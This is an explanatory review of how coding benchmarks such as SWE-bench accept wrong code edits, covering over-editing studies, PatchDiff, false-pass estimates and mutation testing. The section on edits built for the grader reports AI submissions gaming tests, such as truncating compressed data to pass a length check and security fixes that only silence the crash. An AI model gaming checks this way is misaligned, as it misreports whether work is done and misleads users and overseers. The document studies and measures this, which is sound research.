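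Both studies use planted bugs with tiny fixes, which make extra edits easy to spot but may not represent ordinary work. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied repository-level tasks instead. They took 6,728 passing submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 18 models and divided each into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. Then they undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

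They illustrate the method with an invented bug in which `parse_date("")` raises an error instead of returning `None`. A submission contains four blocks: the fix, an extra type check, a renamed variable and a debugging message. Undoing the fix makes the test fail, but undoing any of the other three doesn't, so those three are unneeded.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in a model's submission were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' own edits. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but most of the extra edits added tests or documentation.

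A block can also count as unneeded because the tests fail to check something useful that it does. To separate these cases, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write small scripts that called the changed code. They ran the scripts on the submission with the block, on the submission without it and on the developers' version. This covered 3,559 blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded:

| How the developers' version behaved | Blocks | Share |
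|---|---|---|
| Like the submission with the block | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Like the submission without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Mixed results | 133 | 3.7% |
| Like neither | 169 | 4.7% |
| No difference found between the versions | 408 | 11.5% |

The first row contains behaviour that the developers also introduced but the tests never checked. The second contains behaviour changes that the developers didn't make and the tests also missed. There was about one such block for every four submissions, though a single submission can contain several.

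Some of the 1,586 may be reasonable precautions rather than damage, such as raising a clear error on bad input, and the scripts can't measure whether a user would want them. The count also depends on which inputs the scripts use. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged 388 of the blocks and found a change in behaviour in 81% of them, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

If blocks that match the developers' behaviour count as needed, the unneeded share falls to 7.5% for the models and 3% for the developers, which reverses the comparison between them. But this measure favours the developers by design, because their edit is the standard and any block of theirs that changes behaviour automatically matches it.

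The resolve rate does not reflect these differences. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per solved task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet.

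## What do wrong edits that pass the tests look like?

Unrequested changes cause some false passes, but often the requested change itself works on the inputs in the tests and fails on others. The examples below are from tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with the code simplified.

### A missing string conversion

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a command that opens `psql`, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases. In the task django-10973, the assistant must change this command to start `psql` with Python's `subprocess.run` function and pass the password in the environment variable `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables must be text, so the reference edit converts the password to a string.

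```python
# Reference edit
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# Wrong edit
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd

# Benchmark's test: both edits pass
assert password_sent({'password': 'secret'}) == 'secret'

# Added test: only the reference edit passes
assert password_sent({'password': 123456}) == '123456'
```

Calling `str` on a string changes nothing, so the two edits behave identically for every password that is already a string. Yu and colleagues, who wrote stronger tests for the benchmark, found 25 submissions that omitted the conversion and passed the original test. One of them came from TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, which then topped the leaderboard.

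It is debatable whether these submissions deserve to fail, because the request doesn't mention passwords that aren't strings. But with these submissions, `psql` would fail to start for someone who typed a numeric password into Django's settings without quotation marks.

The same test has another gap because it starts with no `PGPASSWORD` in the environment and replaces `subprocess.run` with a stand-in that always succeeds. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted wrong edits in this task, and the test accepted one that skips error checking and fails if `PGPASSWORD` is already set.

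### A change that breaks another function

Django's `escape` function inserts codes in place of characters that have a special meaning in HTML. Another function, `urlize`, has to convert the codes back before it turns web addresses into links. The edit requested in django-11276 changes the format of the codes that `escape` produces. This simplified version handles only the apostrophe, whose code changes from `&#39;` to `&#x27;`.

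```python
# Reference edit: updates both functions
def escape(text):
    return text.replace("'", "&#x27;")

def urlize(text):
    return link(text.replace("&#x27;", "'"))

# Wrong edit: same escape, but urlize keeps the old code
def urlize(text):
    return link(text.replace("&#39;", "'"))

# Benchmark's test: both edits pass
assert escape("it's") == "it&#x27;s"

# Added test: only the reference edit passes
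address = "example.com/it's"
assert urlize(escape(address)) == link(address)
```

The wrong edit, which TRAE also submitted, does what the request describes. It doesn't change `urlize`, but `urlize` now receives a code it doesn't recognise and puts that code in the link. A reviewer who read only the changed lines would see nothing wrong.

Li and colleagues caught the fault with a test that sends text through both functions and checks the final address. In the simplified version, this is a pass-to-pass test because both original functions use the old format.

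### A validity check switched off

SymPy, the algebra library, does not allow points with imaginary coordinates. Its `evaluate(False)` mode stores expressions without working them out. In sympy-22714, a user in this mode tried to create the point (1, 2) and got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates are real.

The bug is in how SymPy checks the coordinates. The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. When evaluation is off, it returns an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even if its value is zero.

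```python
# Original
if any(im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError("Imaginary coordinates ...")

# Reference edit
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords):
    raise ValueError("Imaginary coordinates ...")

# Wrong edit
if evaluate:
    if any(im(a) for a in coords):
        raise ValueError("Imaginary coordinates ...")

# A test of the reported example: both edits pass
with evaluate(False):
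    Point2D(1, 2)

# Added test: only the reference edit passes
with raises(ValueError):
    Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)
```

The reference edit checks whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. The wrong edit, from an agent called CodeStory, skips the check whenever evaluation is off. SymPy then accepts the user's point, but it also wrongly accepts a point with the coordinate `I`, its name for the square root of −1.

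Wang and colleagues found the fault by generating a test on which the two edits behave differently. The original code also passes this test, because it already rejects imaginary coordinates. A test that only repeats the reported example can't catch the wrong edit, because removing an unwanted error and removing the whole check have the same effect on valid input.

### Inputs on which two calculations agree

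OPTICS is a method in the scikit-learn library for finding clusters in data. Its `min_samples` setting can be a fraction of the dataset, which the program must convert to a whole number of data points. In scikit-learn-14496, a fraction caused a `TypeError`.

An edit can get a whole number by truncating (dropping everything after the decimal point) or by rounding to the nearest one. For example, multiplying a fraction of 0.1 by 50 data points gives 5 with either method, but with 58 points the product is 5.8, which truncates to 5 and rounds to 6. Li and colleagues report that both methods give the same result on all the benchmark's inputs. When they added inputs on which the results differ, some submissions that had passed failed.

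A report of a crash doesn't show which calculation is right, so it may be unfair to reject an edit for choosing the other one. Wang and colleagues describe a clearer mistake in the same task. An agent called Learn-by-interact removed the `TypeError`, but its version raised a `ValueError` for some fractions between 0 and 1. The request was to make those fractions work.

### Three classifications

Yu, Li and Wang and their colleagues each sorted a sample of cases by hand, but they sorted different things.

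| Study | What it sorts | Sample | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Errors in submissions | 100 submissions that passed the original tests and failed stronger ones | Logic errors 47%, incomplete fixes 35%, type mismatches 7%, boundary errors 6%, off-by-one errors 1%, other 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Weaknesses in tests | 77 tasks in which planted wrong edits passed | Too few inputs 55.8%, untested paths 19.5%, weak assertions 16.9%, missing environment 7.8% |
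| Wang and colleagues | Differences from the reference edit | 77 passing submissions that behaved differently from it | Similar but divergent 46.8%, changes more behaviour 27.3%, no changes in common 20.8%, lacks a change 5.2% |

An edit with a logic error follows the wrong rule. For example, Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. The button appeared only for users with permission to change records, and the task in django-16527 was to require permission to add them instead. One submission required both permissions. It passed the original tests because none of them included a user who could add records but not change them.

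An incomplete fix applies the right rule in only some of the places that need it. In sympy-12489, programmers who defined their own version of SymPy's `Permutation` class got ordinary `Permutation` objects back from its operations. One submission corrected part of the constructor but not the internal methods that create most of the objects. A boundary error affects an extreme case, such as an empty input. In sphinx-8265, the task was to make the documentation tool Sphinx print expressions like `A[1, 2]` without extra parentheses. One submission also removed the parentheses from `A[()]`, leaving `A[]`, which isn't valid Python.

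Some edits fit more than one of these groups. The Sphinx edit could also count as an incomplete fix, since it handles every tuple except the empty one. In slides for a 2026 conference, Yu and colleagues give different figures for 100 submissions: 46% logic errors, 29% incomplete fixes, 13% type mismatches and 12% boundary errors, which now include off-by-one errors. They report an agreement score of 0.67 between the people who sorted the submissions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Logic errors and incomplete fixes together make up most of the sample in both counts, 82% in the earlier one and 75% in the later one.

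Yu and colleagues' sample contains only submissions that passed the original tests, so it excludes any type or boundary errors that those tests caught. The small share of such errors in the sample therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that language models have largely solved "surface-level code correctness".

**Weaknesses in tests.** Li and colleagues looked at why planted wrong edits had passed and found that in most of the tasks, the tests tried too few inputs. For example, django-11239 concerns several settings for secure database connections, but the test tries only one combination. Another weakness is an untested path, a part of the edit that the tests never reach. In django-11095, developers can supply their own version of a method or rely on the default, but the test covers only a developer's own version.

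Tests with weak assertions run the right code but don't check enough of the result. Django's `Paginator` splits a long list into pages, and the task in django-9296 is to add a way to loop over them. Each item should be a `Page` object, but the test converts each page to a list and compares only the contents, so three planted edits that returned plain lists passed. The remaining group, missing environment, includes the `PGPASSWORD` test, which never starts with the variable already set.

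These percentages describe gaps that planted edits exposed, so they don't measure how often AI systems make the corresponding mistakes. Li and colleagues separately examined 66 real submissions that their new tests had rejected. Better-chosen inputs caught 54.5% of them, and 40.9% failed a test that followed data through several functions, as in django-11276. The other three failed only after an object had changed state. In django-12965, for instance, deleting records worked on a fresh database query but not on one that the program had already run.

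Tests that follow data between functions therefore seem to matter more for real submissions than the four groups of weaknesses suggest. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues planted their edits only inside functions that the reference edit changes.

**Differences from the reference edit.** Wang and colleagues compared each submission's changes with those in the reference edit. A "similar but divergent" submission changes the same behaviour as the reference edit but gives different results on some inputs. Only four of the 77 submissions lacked a change that the reference edit makes, while 21 changed something extra. This does not necessarily contradict the 35% of incomplete fixes in the sample of Yu and colleagues, because an edit that changes the right behaviour but misses some inputs can count as incomplete in one study and as similar but divergent in the other.

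A submission can also differ from the reference edit without being wrong. In sympy-23262, SymPy has to put a comma in one-item tuples when it generates Python code, as in `(1,)`. The reference edit adds the comma to every tuple, so it writes an empty one as `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. One submission correctly writes it as `()`. Wang and colleagues list the two edits as similar but divergent.

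They could be certain that a submission was wrong in only 22 of the 77 cases. Four were correct, and the requests were too vague to decide the other 51. The 22 wrong ones give a better picture of false passes:

- 11 did what the request asked and broke something else, as in sympy-22714.
- 6 fixed the problem for only some valid inputs, as in scikit-learn-14496.
- 3 made an unrelated change. In django-15104, a submission fixed the bug but also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the item appeared twice.
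- 2 contained a plain mistake. In sympy-20801, a submission tried to catch a type of error that the file never defines, and no test reached that line.

In eight of the 22, the fault came from a change with no counterpart in the reference edit.

### Security fixes that only stop the crash

Security researchers often report a flaw together with an input that makes the program crash. Many benchmarks of security fixes then run the edited program on that input and accept the edit if the crash is gone. An edit can pass by blocking that one route to the flaw without fixing the flaw itself.

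*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, the researchers tested AI agents' fixes with the tests that the project's maintainers had added alongside their own fix. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash on about 90% of the bugs but passed the maintainers' tests on about 61%. A third of the Claude Opus 4.7 fixes that stopped the crash failed those tests.

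In one example from the programming language PHP, the maintainers fixed a crash by correcting the faulty logic. A wrong fix raises an error whenever the inputs look unusual, which prevents the crash but also breaks calls that PHP should accept. Both fixes pass PHP's existing tests, and only the test that came with the maintainers' fix distinguishes them. The study calls a fix that leaves the flaw in place "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people then believe the problem is solved.

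Some of the fixes that failed may have been correct. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark recorded a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file. The share of fixes that actually leave a flaw could therefore be lower than a third.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet for the password-manager company 1Password, found similar faults in harder cases. The team asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities from 2026, in software that included Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. The models often blocked only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that made the tests pass without fixing the underlying cause. Some fixes also changed other program behavior. The team chose flaws whose official fixes span several files, functions or code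 paths, so the results may not apply to simpler bugs. The two models did most of the grading, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

### Honest near misses and edits built for the grader

Most of these wrong edits look like sincere attempts. For example, a program that leaves out `str` still works for anyone whose password is text. Other submissions contain code whose only use is to make a test pass.

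Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, used AI agents to write new tests for individual submissions and found both kinds in DeepSWE, a benchmark with tasks written from scratch. In one task, a program saves snapshots of its state in compressed form, and the benchmark's test compares the lengths of two compressed snapshots. A submission from Gemini 3.1 Pro met the length requirement by cutting off the end of the data. In simplified Python, it does this:

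```python
# Wrong edit
if len(compressed) >= len(baseline):
    compressed = compressed[:len(baseline) - 1]

# Benchmark's test: the wrong edit passes
assert len(compressed) < len(baseline)

# Added test: the wrong edit fails
assert decompress(compressed) == snapshot
```

A comment in the submission gives the purpose as "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The shortened data is no longer a valid compressed file, so nobody could restore a snapshot from it. A test that decompresses the data and compares it with the snapshot would catch the problem.

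Another DeepSWE submission, from GPT-5.5, contains a more ordinary mistake, which a human programmer could easily make. The task was to let programmers assign values to every second or third item of a list, or to the items in reverse order. The submission copies the values one at a time, which works when they come from a separate list. The assignment `a[::-1] = a` should reverse the list, but the code overwrites values that it still has to read. Starting from `[1,2,3]`, it produces `[1,2,1]` instead of `[3,2,1]`. The submission passes because the benchmark's tests only use separate lists. Nothing in its code refers to the tests.

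A submission can also pass when it is unfinished. One task from SWE-bench Pro was to make the music server Navidrome record the image files that belong to each album. GPT-5.6-sol wrote the code that finds the images and added a field for them, but didn't create the database column to store them. The benchmark's test only checks that a scan of a folder finds `cover.jpg`. Some of Navidrome's existing tests fail on this submission with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

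The code alone doesn't always show which kind of edit it is. Open Library, an online book catalogue, lets readers attach notes to books, and another SWE-bench Pro task is to move notes from one book record to another. Some notes can't move because the reader already has one at the destination. The program should leave both notes in place, move the rest and count the failures. If there is any conflict, GPT-5.6-sol's submission cancels the whole move and reports exactly one failure. It passes because the benchmark's test has only one note and one conflict, so the correct count is one.

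Yao and colleagues present this as gaming the grader but make no claim about the model's intent. The request describes a conflict that counts as "one failure" and says that the notes should stay unchanged, so a reader could take it to mean that the program should cancel the move. A test with two conflicts would expose the fixed count. A test with one conflict and one note free to move gives stronger evidence that the submission is wrong, because that note should reach its destination and doesn't.

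## How often do wrong edits pass when compared with the developers' fix?

To measure how often wrong edits pass, researchers need a standard other than the tests that accepted them. They usually use the developers' own fix, comparing each passing edit with it and deciding whether any difference is a mistake.

### Program repair before language models

Automated program repair systems faced this problem before coding assistants existed. They take a program that fails at least one of its tests and try small changes until every test passes. GenProg, a well-known system, deletes code or copies it from elsewhere in the same program. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

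Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked 414 of GenProg's edits in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Only 110 really passed the tests. Faulty checks had let the others through. Some scripts, for example, looked only at whether the program exited without an error. Of the 110 that passed, 5 were correct, and those 5 fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

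Of the 110 passing edits, 104 only removed functionality. Typically, one test showed a feature going wrong and no other test checked that the feature worked, so an edit could pass by removing the feature. Some edits to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress any non-empty file. Others removed a badly written safety check from the image library libtiff, reopening a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code.

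Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing edits for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct edits for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) described the problem as overfitting, a term from machine learning. An edit overfits if it passes the tests used to construct it but fails independent tests of the same requirements. The study used 998 faulty programs that students had written for six small assignments. Each assignment had two test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the requirements and one that a program generated to reach every branch of a correct solution.

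GenProg repaired the programs using the instructor's tests, and its edits were then graded on the generated suite. The median edit passed all the tests used to build it but only 75% of the generated ones. The 75% is a share of tests, so it doesn't show what share of the edits were wrong. The students' own fixes overfitted too, and GenProg did not do significantly better than the students.

SWE-bench hides its tests, so an AI system can't search for an edit that satisfies them. But coding agents often write their own tests and revise their edits until they pass those tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, review such an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At first, 229 edits passed the AI-written tests, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. After a round of revisions, 251 passed the AI-written tests, and 64 of those (25.5%) failed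 the hidden ones. The number of edits that passed both sets of tests rose by 8, while the number that passed only the AI-written set rose by 14.

### An audit by reading: SWE-Bench+

In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), an early audit of SWE-bench, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues examined the edits submitted by SWE-agent running GPT-4, which had been credited with solving 286 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks (12.47%). Only 251 of these had test logs showing that every test passed. Three of the researchers separately compared each of the 251 edits with the reference edit and the request, then discussed their disagreements.

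They attributed 78 passes (31.08%) to weak tests. In Aleithan's 2025 master's thesis, which has the same title, the figure for the same 251 submissions is 62 (24.70%).

| Verdict | 2024 paper | 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fix | 32 | 19 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 33 |
| Changes different files or functions | 9 | 10 |
| **Total attributed to weak tests** | **78** | **62** |
| Request or comments gave away the solution | 82 | 84 |
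| Remaining submissions, counted as correct | 91 | 105 |
| Resolve rate after removals | 3.97% | 4.58% |

Since the submissions didn't change, the gap between the two columns comes entirely from how people labelled them.

The fall in the resolve rate from 12.47% to 3.97% can easily be mistaken for the effect of weak tests. Of the 8.5 points, weak tests account for 3.4 and leaked solutions for 3.6. The other 1.5 points come from the 35 submissions that the logs didn't confirm. (The 2024 paper also gives the new rate as 5.49% in one place, which is the result if those 35 keep their credit.)

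Leaked solutions are a different problem, because if a user pastes the fix into a bug report and the AI system copies it, the edit may be correct and should then pass the tests. The leak only casts doubt on whether the system could have found the fix unaided. Aleithan's thesis includes a test of this with another system, AutoCodeRover running GPT-4o, which had solved 64 tasks whose text contained the solution or a hint. After the solutions and hints were removed, it still solved 39.

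Some of the verdicts about weak tests are also questionable. An edit to a different file from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong, because some bugs can be fixed in more than one place. Wu and colleagues cite an older study of 177 correct edits, 45 of which had different text from the developers' versions, and some of those were in a different location.

Even the paper's main example of a wrong fix is doubtful. The request was to let programmers loop backwards over Django's `OrderedSet`, a collection that keeps its items in order. Aleithan and colleagues call the submission wrong because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the reference edit reverses the whole dictionary. But looping backwards over a Python dictionary gives only its keys, and `OrderedSet` stores its items as those keys. As described, the two edits would produce the same result, which a quick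 run of both on a small set would have shown.

### The test files that SWE-bench leaves out

Wang and colleagues ran code to audit all 877 passing submissions to SWE-bench Verified from three systems: CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. They began with existing tests from the projects.

Since SWE-bench skips any test file that the pull request didn't change, Wang and colleagues ran every available test file on each submission and on the reference edit. They counted a submission as wrong if it failed any test that the reference edit passed. To exclude flaky tests, they ran each of those tests 20 more times on the reference edit. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on spaces at the ends of lines.

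Of the 877 submissions, 68 failed, or 7.8%. (This is a share of the passing patches, although the abstract describes it as a share of "all patches".) Removing the 68 failures lowers the three systems' average resolve rate by 4.5 points, from 58.5% to 53.9%.

One of the 68 was CodeStory's submission for django-13279. Django encodes the session data it stores, such as who is logged in. The task was to make Django write this data in an older format when a certain setting is on. The submission passed the tests in the files the pull request had changed, but a test elsewhere in the project failed because Django's existing function for reading the old format couldn't read what the submission wrote.

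These failures are fairly strong evidence of mistakes, because the project's developers wrote the tests and their own fix passes them. This gap is also easy to close. Wang and colleagues suggest running all of a project's tests by default, except those that don't concern what the program does.

### How PatchDiff looks for a difference

A submission can pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. To find more mistakes, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that tell a submission apart from the reference edit. If the code of the two is identical apart from comments, PatchDiff skips the submission. Otherwise, it works as follows:

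1. **Find functions to test.** PatchDiff runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of calls from each test to any function that either edit changed. The first function in the chain that isn't part of the tests becomes a target. Suppose both edits change `top_n`, and an existing test calls a function `podium`, which calls `top_n`. The target is then `podium`. Developers usually have definite expectations about functions that their tests call directly.
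2. **Choose up to ten targets.** PatchDiff prefers those with the fewest calls between the target and the changed code, because the model can follow a short chain more easily.
3. **Ask for tests.** For each target, the model receives both edits, the relevant code and an example chain of calls from each version. Its instructions are to work out how the edits affect the target, then write a test file that passes under one edit and fails under the other. It makes ten attempts per target.
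4. **Repair broken tests.** If a file doesn't separate the two edits and some of its tests fail under both, the model sees the results from the reference version and corrects the tests to pass there. It gets two rounds of this.
5. **Filter the results.** PatchDiff drops tests that reach the changed code through a function other than a target. It then runs each remaining test 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if it passes every time on one and fails at least once on the other.

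When the model has guessed the wrong expected value, the repair step replaces it with whatever the developers' version returns, so that version defines what the program should do.

The last filter works well against tests that fail at random half the time, but less well against tests that fail less often. A test that fails at random once in 30 runs has about a 50% chance of passing 20 in a row. The chance that it passes all 20 runs on one version but not on the other is also about 50%, and PatchDiff keeps the test when that happens. Wang and colleagues mention no such test among the cases they later examined by hand.

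They also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, which aim to run as much of the code as possible. On 133 submissions that used a suitable version of Python, PatchDiff found a difference in 56 and the other two found none. This mostly reflects trouble running the tools, since Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of the submissions and CoverUp for 40. CoverUp generated its tests from the reference version alone, which may be why it found no differences even in the 40 submissions it tested.

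PatchDiff found a difference between the submission and the reference edit in 260 of the 877 cases, or 29.6%.

| | CodeStory | Learn-by-interact | OpenHands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing submissions | 311 | 301 | 265 | 877 |
| Fail when all the developers' tests run | 26 | 23 | 19 | 68 |
| Behave differently in a PatchDiff test | 91 | 97 | 72 | 260 |
| Behave differently but pass all the developers' tests | 74 | 81 | 60 | 215 |

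PatchDiff found a difference in only 45 of the 68 submissions that failed the developers' tests. The other 23 also behave differently from the developers' fix, because at least one of those tests passes on the fix and fails on the submission. A submission may therefore be wrong even when PatchDiff finds no difference. PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably find more differences.

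### From different behaviour to wrong edits

Wang and colleagues sorted a sample of 77 of these 260 submissions by hand. One of the researchers judged every case from the request, the reference edit and the test results, and discussed the ambiguous ones with a colleague. They judged 22 wrong (28.6%) and 4 correct, and left 51 undecided. Running all the developers' tests would have caught only half of the 22 wrong submissions.

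To estimate the number of wrong edits among all 877, they assumed that the other differing submissions were wrong at the same rate. Then they added the 23 that had failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff noticing:

*wrong edits ≈ 260 × 22/77 + 23 ≈ 97*

The 97 undeserved passes make up 11.0% of the passing submissions, according to Wang and colleagues. The three systems attempted 500 tasks each, so 97 undeserved passes in 1,500 attempts would raise the average resolve rate by about 6.5 points. The body of the paper gives 6.4 points, which is the rounded 11.0% multiplied by the average resolve rate of 58.5%. The abstract and the ICSE 2026 conference listing give 6.2, which doesn't follow from the published counts.

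A different calculation gives a higher estimate. All 68 submissions that failed the developers' tests count as wrong, so only the other 215 need an estimate. In the sample, 66 submissions had passed all the developers' tests, and 11 of those were wrong. Applying that rate to the 215 adds about 36, for a total of about 104 wrong edits. This is 11.8% of the passing submissions, or 6.9 percentage points of the resolve rate.

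The small sample matters more than the choice of formula. Wang and colleagues give a margin of error of 9.39 percentage points, so the 28.6% could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 38%. The share of wrong edits among passing submissions would then be between about 8% and 14%. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed the study, prefer to report the direct counts and treat the extrapolation as depending on how the sample was drawn.

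The false-pass rate is the share of all wrong edits that pass the tests, so it differs from the 11.0%. The three systems failed 623 of their 1,500 attempts. If all 623 were wrong edits, then about 720 edits were wrong and 97 of them, or roughly 13%, passed the tests. The rate would be higher if some of the 623 were correct edits that failed the tests, or attempts that produced no edit.

The estimate also treats every undecided submission as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same formula would give about 270 wrong edits, or 31% of the passing submissions. The evidence therefore leaves a wide range, mostly because of cases that people examined but couldn't settle. Wang and colleagues found that 22 of the 26 cases they could decide were wrong, but this doesn't narrow the range, because a clear mistake may be easier to establish than correctness.

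### Differences that the request does not settle

An edit can behave differently from the reference edit and still be correct. In two of the four correct submissions, the difference came from a change in the reference edit that was unrelated to the request. In the other two, PatchDiff's test used invalid input, for which the program has no defined behaviour, similar to the call to `top_n` with a negative `n`.

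Earlier research on program repair also produced false alarms like these. Wu and colleagues describe a study that used generated tests to recheck 257 edits to Java programs that people had labelled correct. In these tests, 16 of the edits behaved differently from the developers' versions. On closer inspection, ten of the 16 were wrong and had been mislabelled, while the other six were false alarms caused by invalid inputs or peculiarities of the developers' code.

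The undecided submissions are harder to judge because the inputs are valid and the request doesn't specify what should happen. In matplotlib-25311, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save a figure with Python's `pickle` module, which stores objects so a program can load them later. The error occurred because `pickle` cannot store the figure's canvas, the object that draws the figure on the screen.

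CodeStory's submission replaces the canvas with an empty value when the program saves the figure, which Wang and colleagues note is a common way to handle such errors. The value stays empty after loading. The reference edit looks up the canvas whenever the program needs it, so it is available again after loading. Both edits stop the reported error. A test that checks for the canvas after loading would tell them apart, but the request doesn't state that requirement.

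Qi and colleagues did not have this difficulty. They emphasise that the correct behaviour was clear for every bug they examined, and their verdicts always agreed with the developers' versions. But many of GenProg's edits removed a whole feature, and it is clear without a detailed specification that gzip, for example, should decompress files. As submissions get closer to the reference edit, the remaining differences are more likely to involve details that nobody wrote down.

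This happened even though SWE-bench Verified contains only tasks that passed a human check for vague requests. A request can be clear enough for a programmer to start work and still leave many details open. If the sample is representative, about 170 of the 877 passing submissions, or one in five, differ from the reference edit in a way the request doesn't settle. The share of tasks with vague requests may be different, because one vague request could produce three undecided submissions, one from each of the three systems, or none if every system happens to make the same choice as the developers.

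Adding reviewers would not necessarily resolve these cases. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 edits, with five people assessing each one. All five agreed on only 118 edits (62.4%). None of the 35 maintained the projects, so they too had to guess what the maintainers wanted.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the undecided cases that benchmarks need requests that specify more of the expected behaviour, and that coding assistants should learn to notice a missing detail and ask the user about it. An assistant has no one to ask in SWE-bench, so it has to guess, and the hidden tests may depend on the guess.

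METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing SWE-bench Verified submissions from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Maintainers apply a broader standard than correctness, since they can reject working code for its style or design. The agents also had no chance to revise their code, which a human contributor would normally get.

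## How does planting wrong edits expose weak tests?

Researchers can also look for gaps in the tests by writing wrong edits on purpose and running the tests on them. If a wrong edit passes, the tests have a gap, and the edit shows roughly where it is. This method can find gaps that comparing submissions with the developers' fix would miss because no AI system has yet submitted a wrong edit that passes through them.

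This technique is called mutation testing. Richard Lipton proposed it in a student paper in 1971 and published a full account with Richard DeMillo and Frederick Sayward in 1978. Their system, which Cummings (2019) reviews in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, worked on Fortran programs.

Jia and Harman describe the procedure in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*. The tester starts from a program that passes all its tests and makes one small change, such as replacing "and" with "or". The tester then runs the tests on the changed program, called a mutant. If the mutant passes them all, the tester can write another test that it fails. In a code-editing benchmark, the starting program is the code with the reference edit applied.

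Nobody can plant every possible mistake, so mutation testing relies on two assumptions from the 1978 paper. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so their faults are small. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests able to detect every small fault will also detect most larger ones. Jia and Harman report an experiment on small programs in which tests written to detect mutants with one change also detected over 99% of those with two or three.

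Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables. Each rule in a table gives the actions to take for some combination of answers to yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions allow over a million possible inputs, but a table with five rules has only 100 entries for the answers, and changing them one at a time gives at most 200 mutants. Tests that kill every killable mutant and use every rule at least once will also expose any other wrong table with the same questions and actions. The proof needs assumptions that ordinary programs don't meet, such as that no two rules lead to the same actions.

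### The mutation score

The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test suite kills, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original program:

*mutation score = mutants killed ÷ non-equivalent mutants*

In the `top_n` example, the three near misses can serve as mutants of the reference edit. Edit A sorts the caller's own list, edit B returns the lowest score first, and edit C drops repeated scores.

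| Test suite | Mutants killed | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | B | 1/3 |
| T1, T2 | B | 1/3 |
| T1, T2, T3 | B, C | 2/3 |
| T1, T2, T3, T4 | A, B, C | 3/3 |
| T1, T3, T4 | A, B, C | 3/3 |

The suite in the last row kills all three mutants, but the unedited code also passes it. A benchmark therefore needs both a high mutation score and the fail-before/pass-after check.

Like the false-pass rate, the mutation score depends on which wrong edits are planted. Adding `sorted(scores)[-n:][::-1]`, which gives the wrong result when `n` is 0, lowers the four tests' score to 3/4. A fifth test that requires an empty list when `n` is 0 detects this edit.

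### Mutants that no test can kill

Suppose a mutation changes `[:n]` to `[0:n]` in the reference edit. Both take the first `n` items, so the result is an equivalent mutant, which no test of the function's behaviour can distinguish from the original. If somebody mistakes it for a real fault, the five tests appear to kill only four mutants out of five, and a programmer could waste hours trying to write a sixth test to kill the last one.

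For most programming languages, no program can recognise equivalent mutants in every case. Budd and colleagues argue that no automatic method can therefore always produce tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant. If one could, running a program and its mutant on those tests would show whether the two are equivalent.

*Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of all mutants are equivalent, and *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites 5% to 20%.

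The share of equivalent mutants is higher among survivors, because tests kill only the mutants that are real faults. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80 of the other 90, then 20 survive and half of those are equivalent. Better tests raise the share further. If they killed 88 of the 90, 10 of the 12 survivors would be equivalent.

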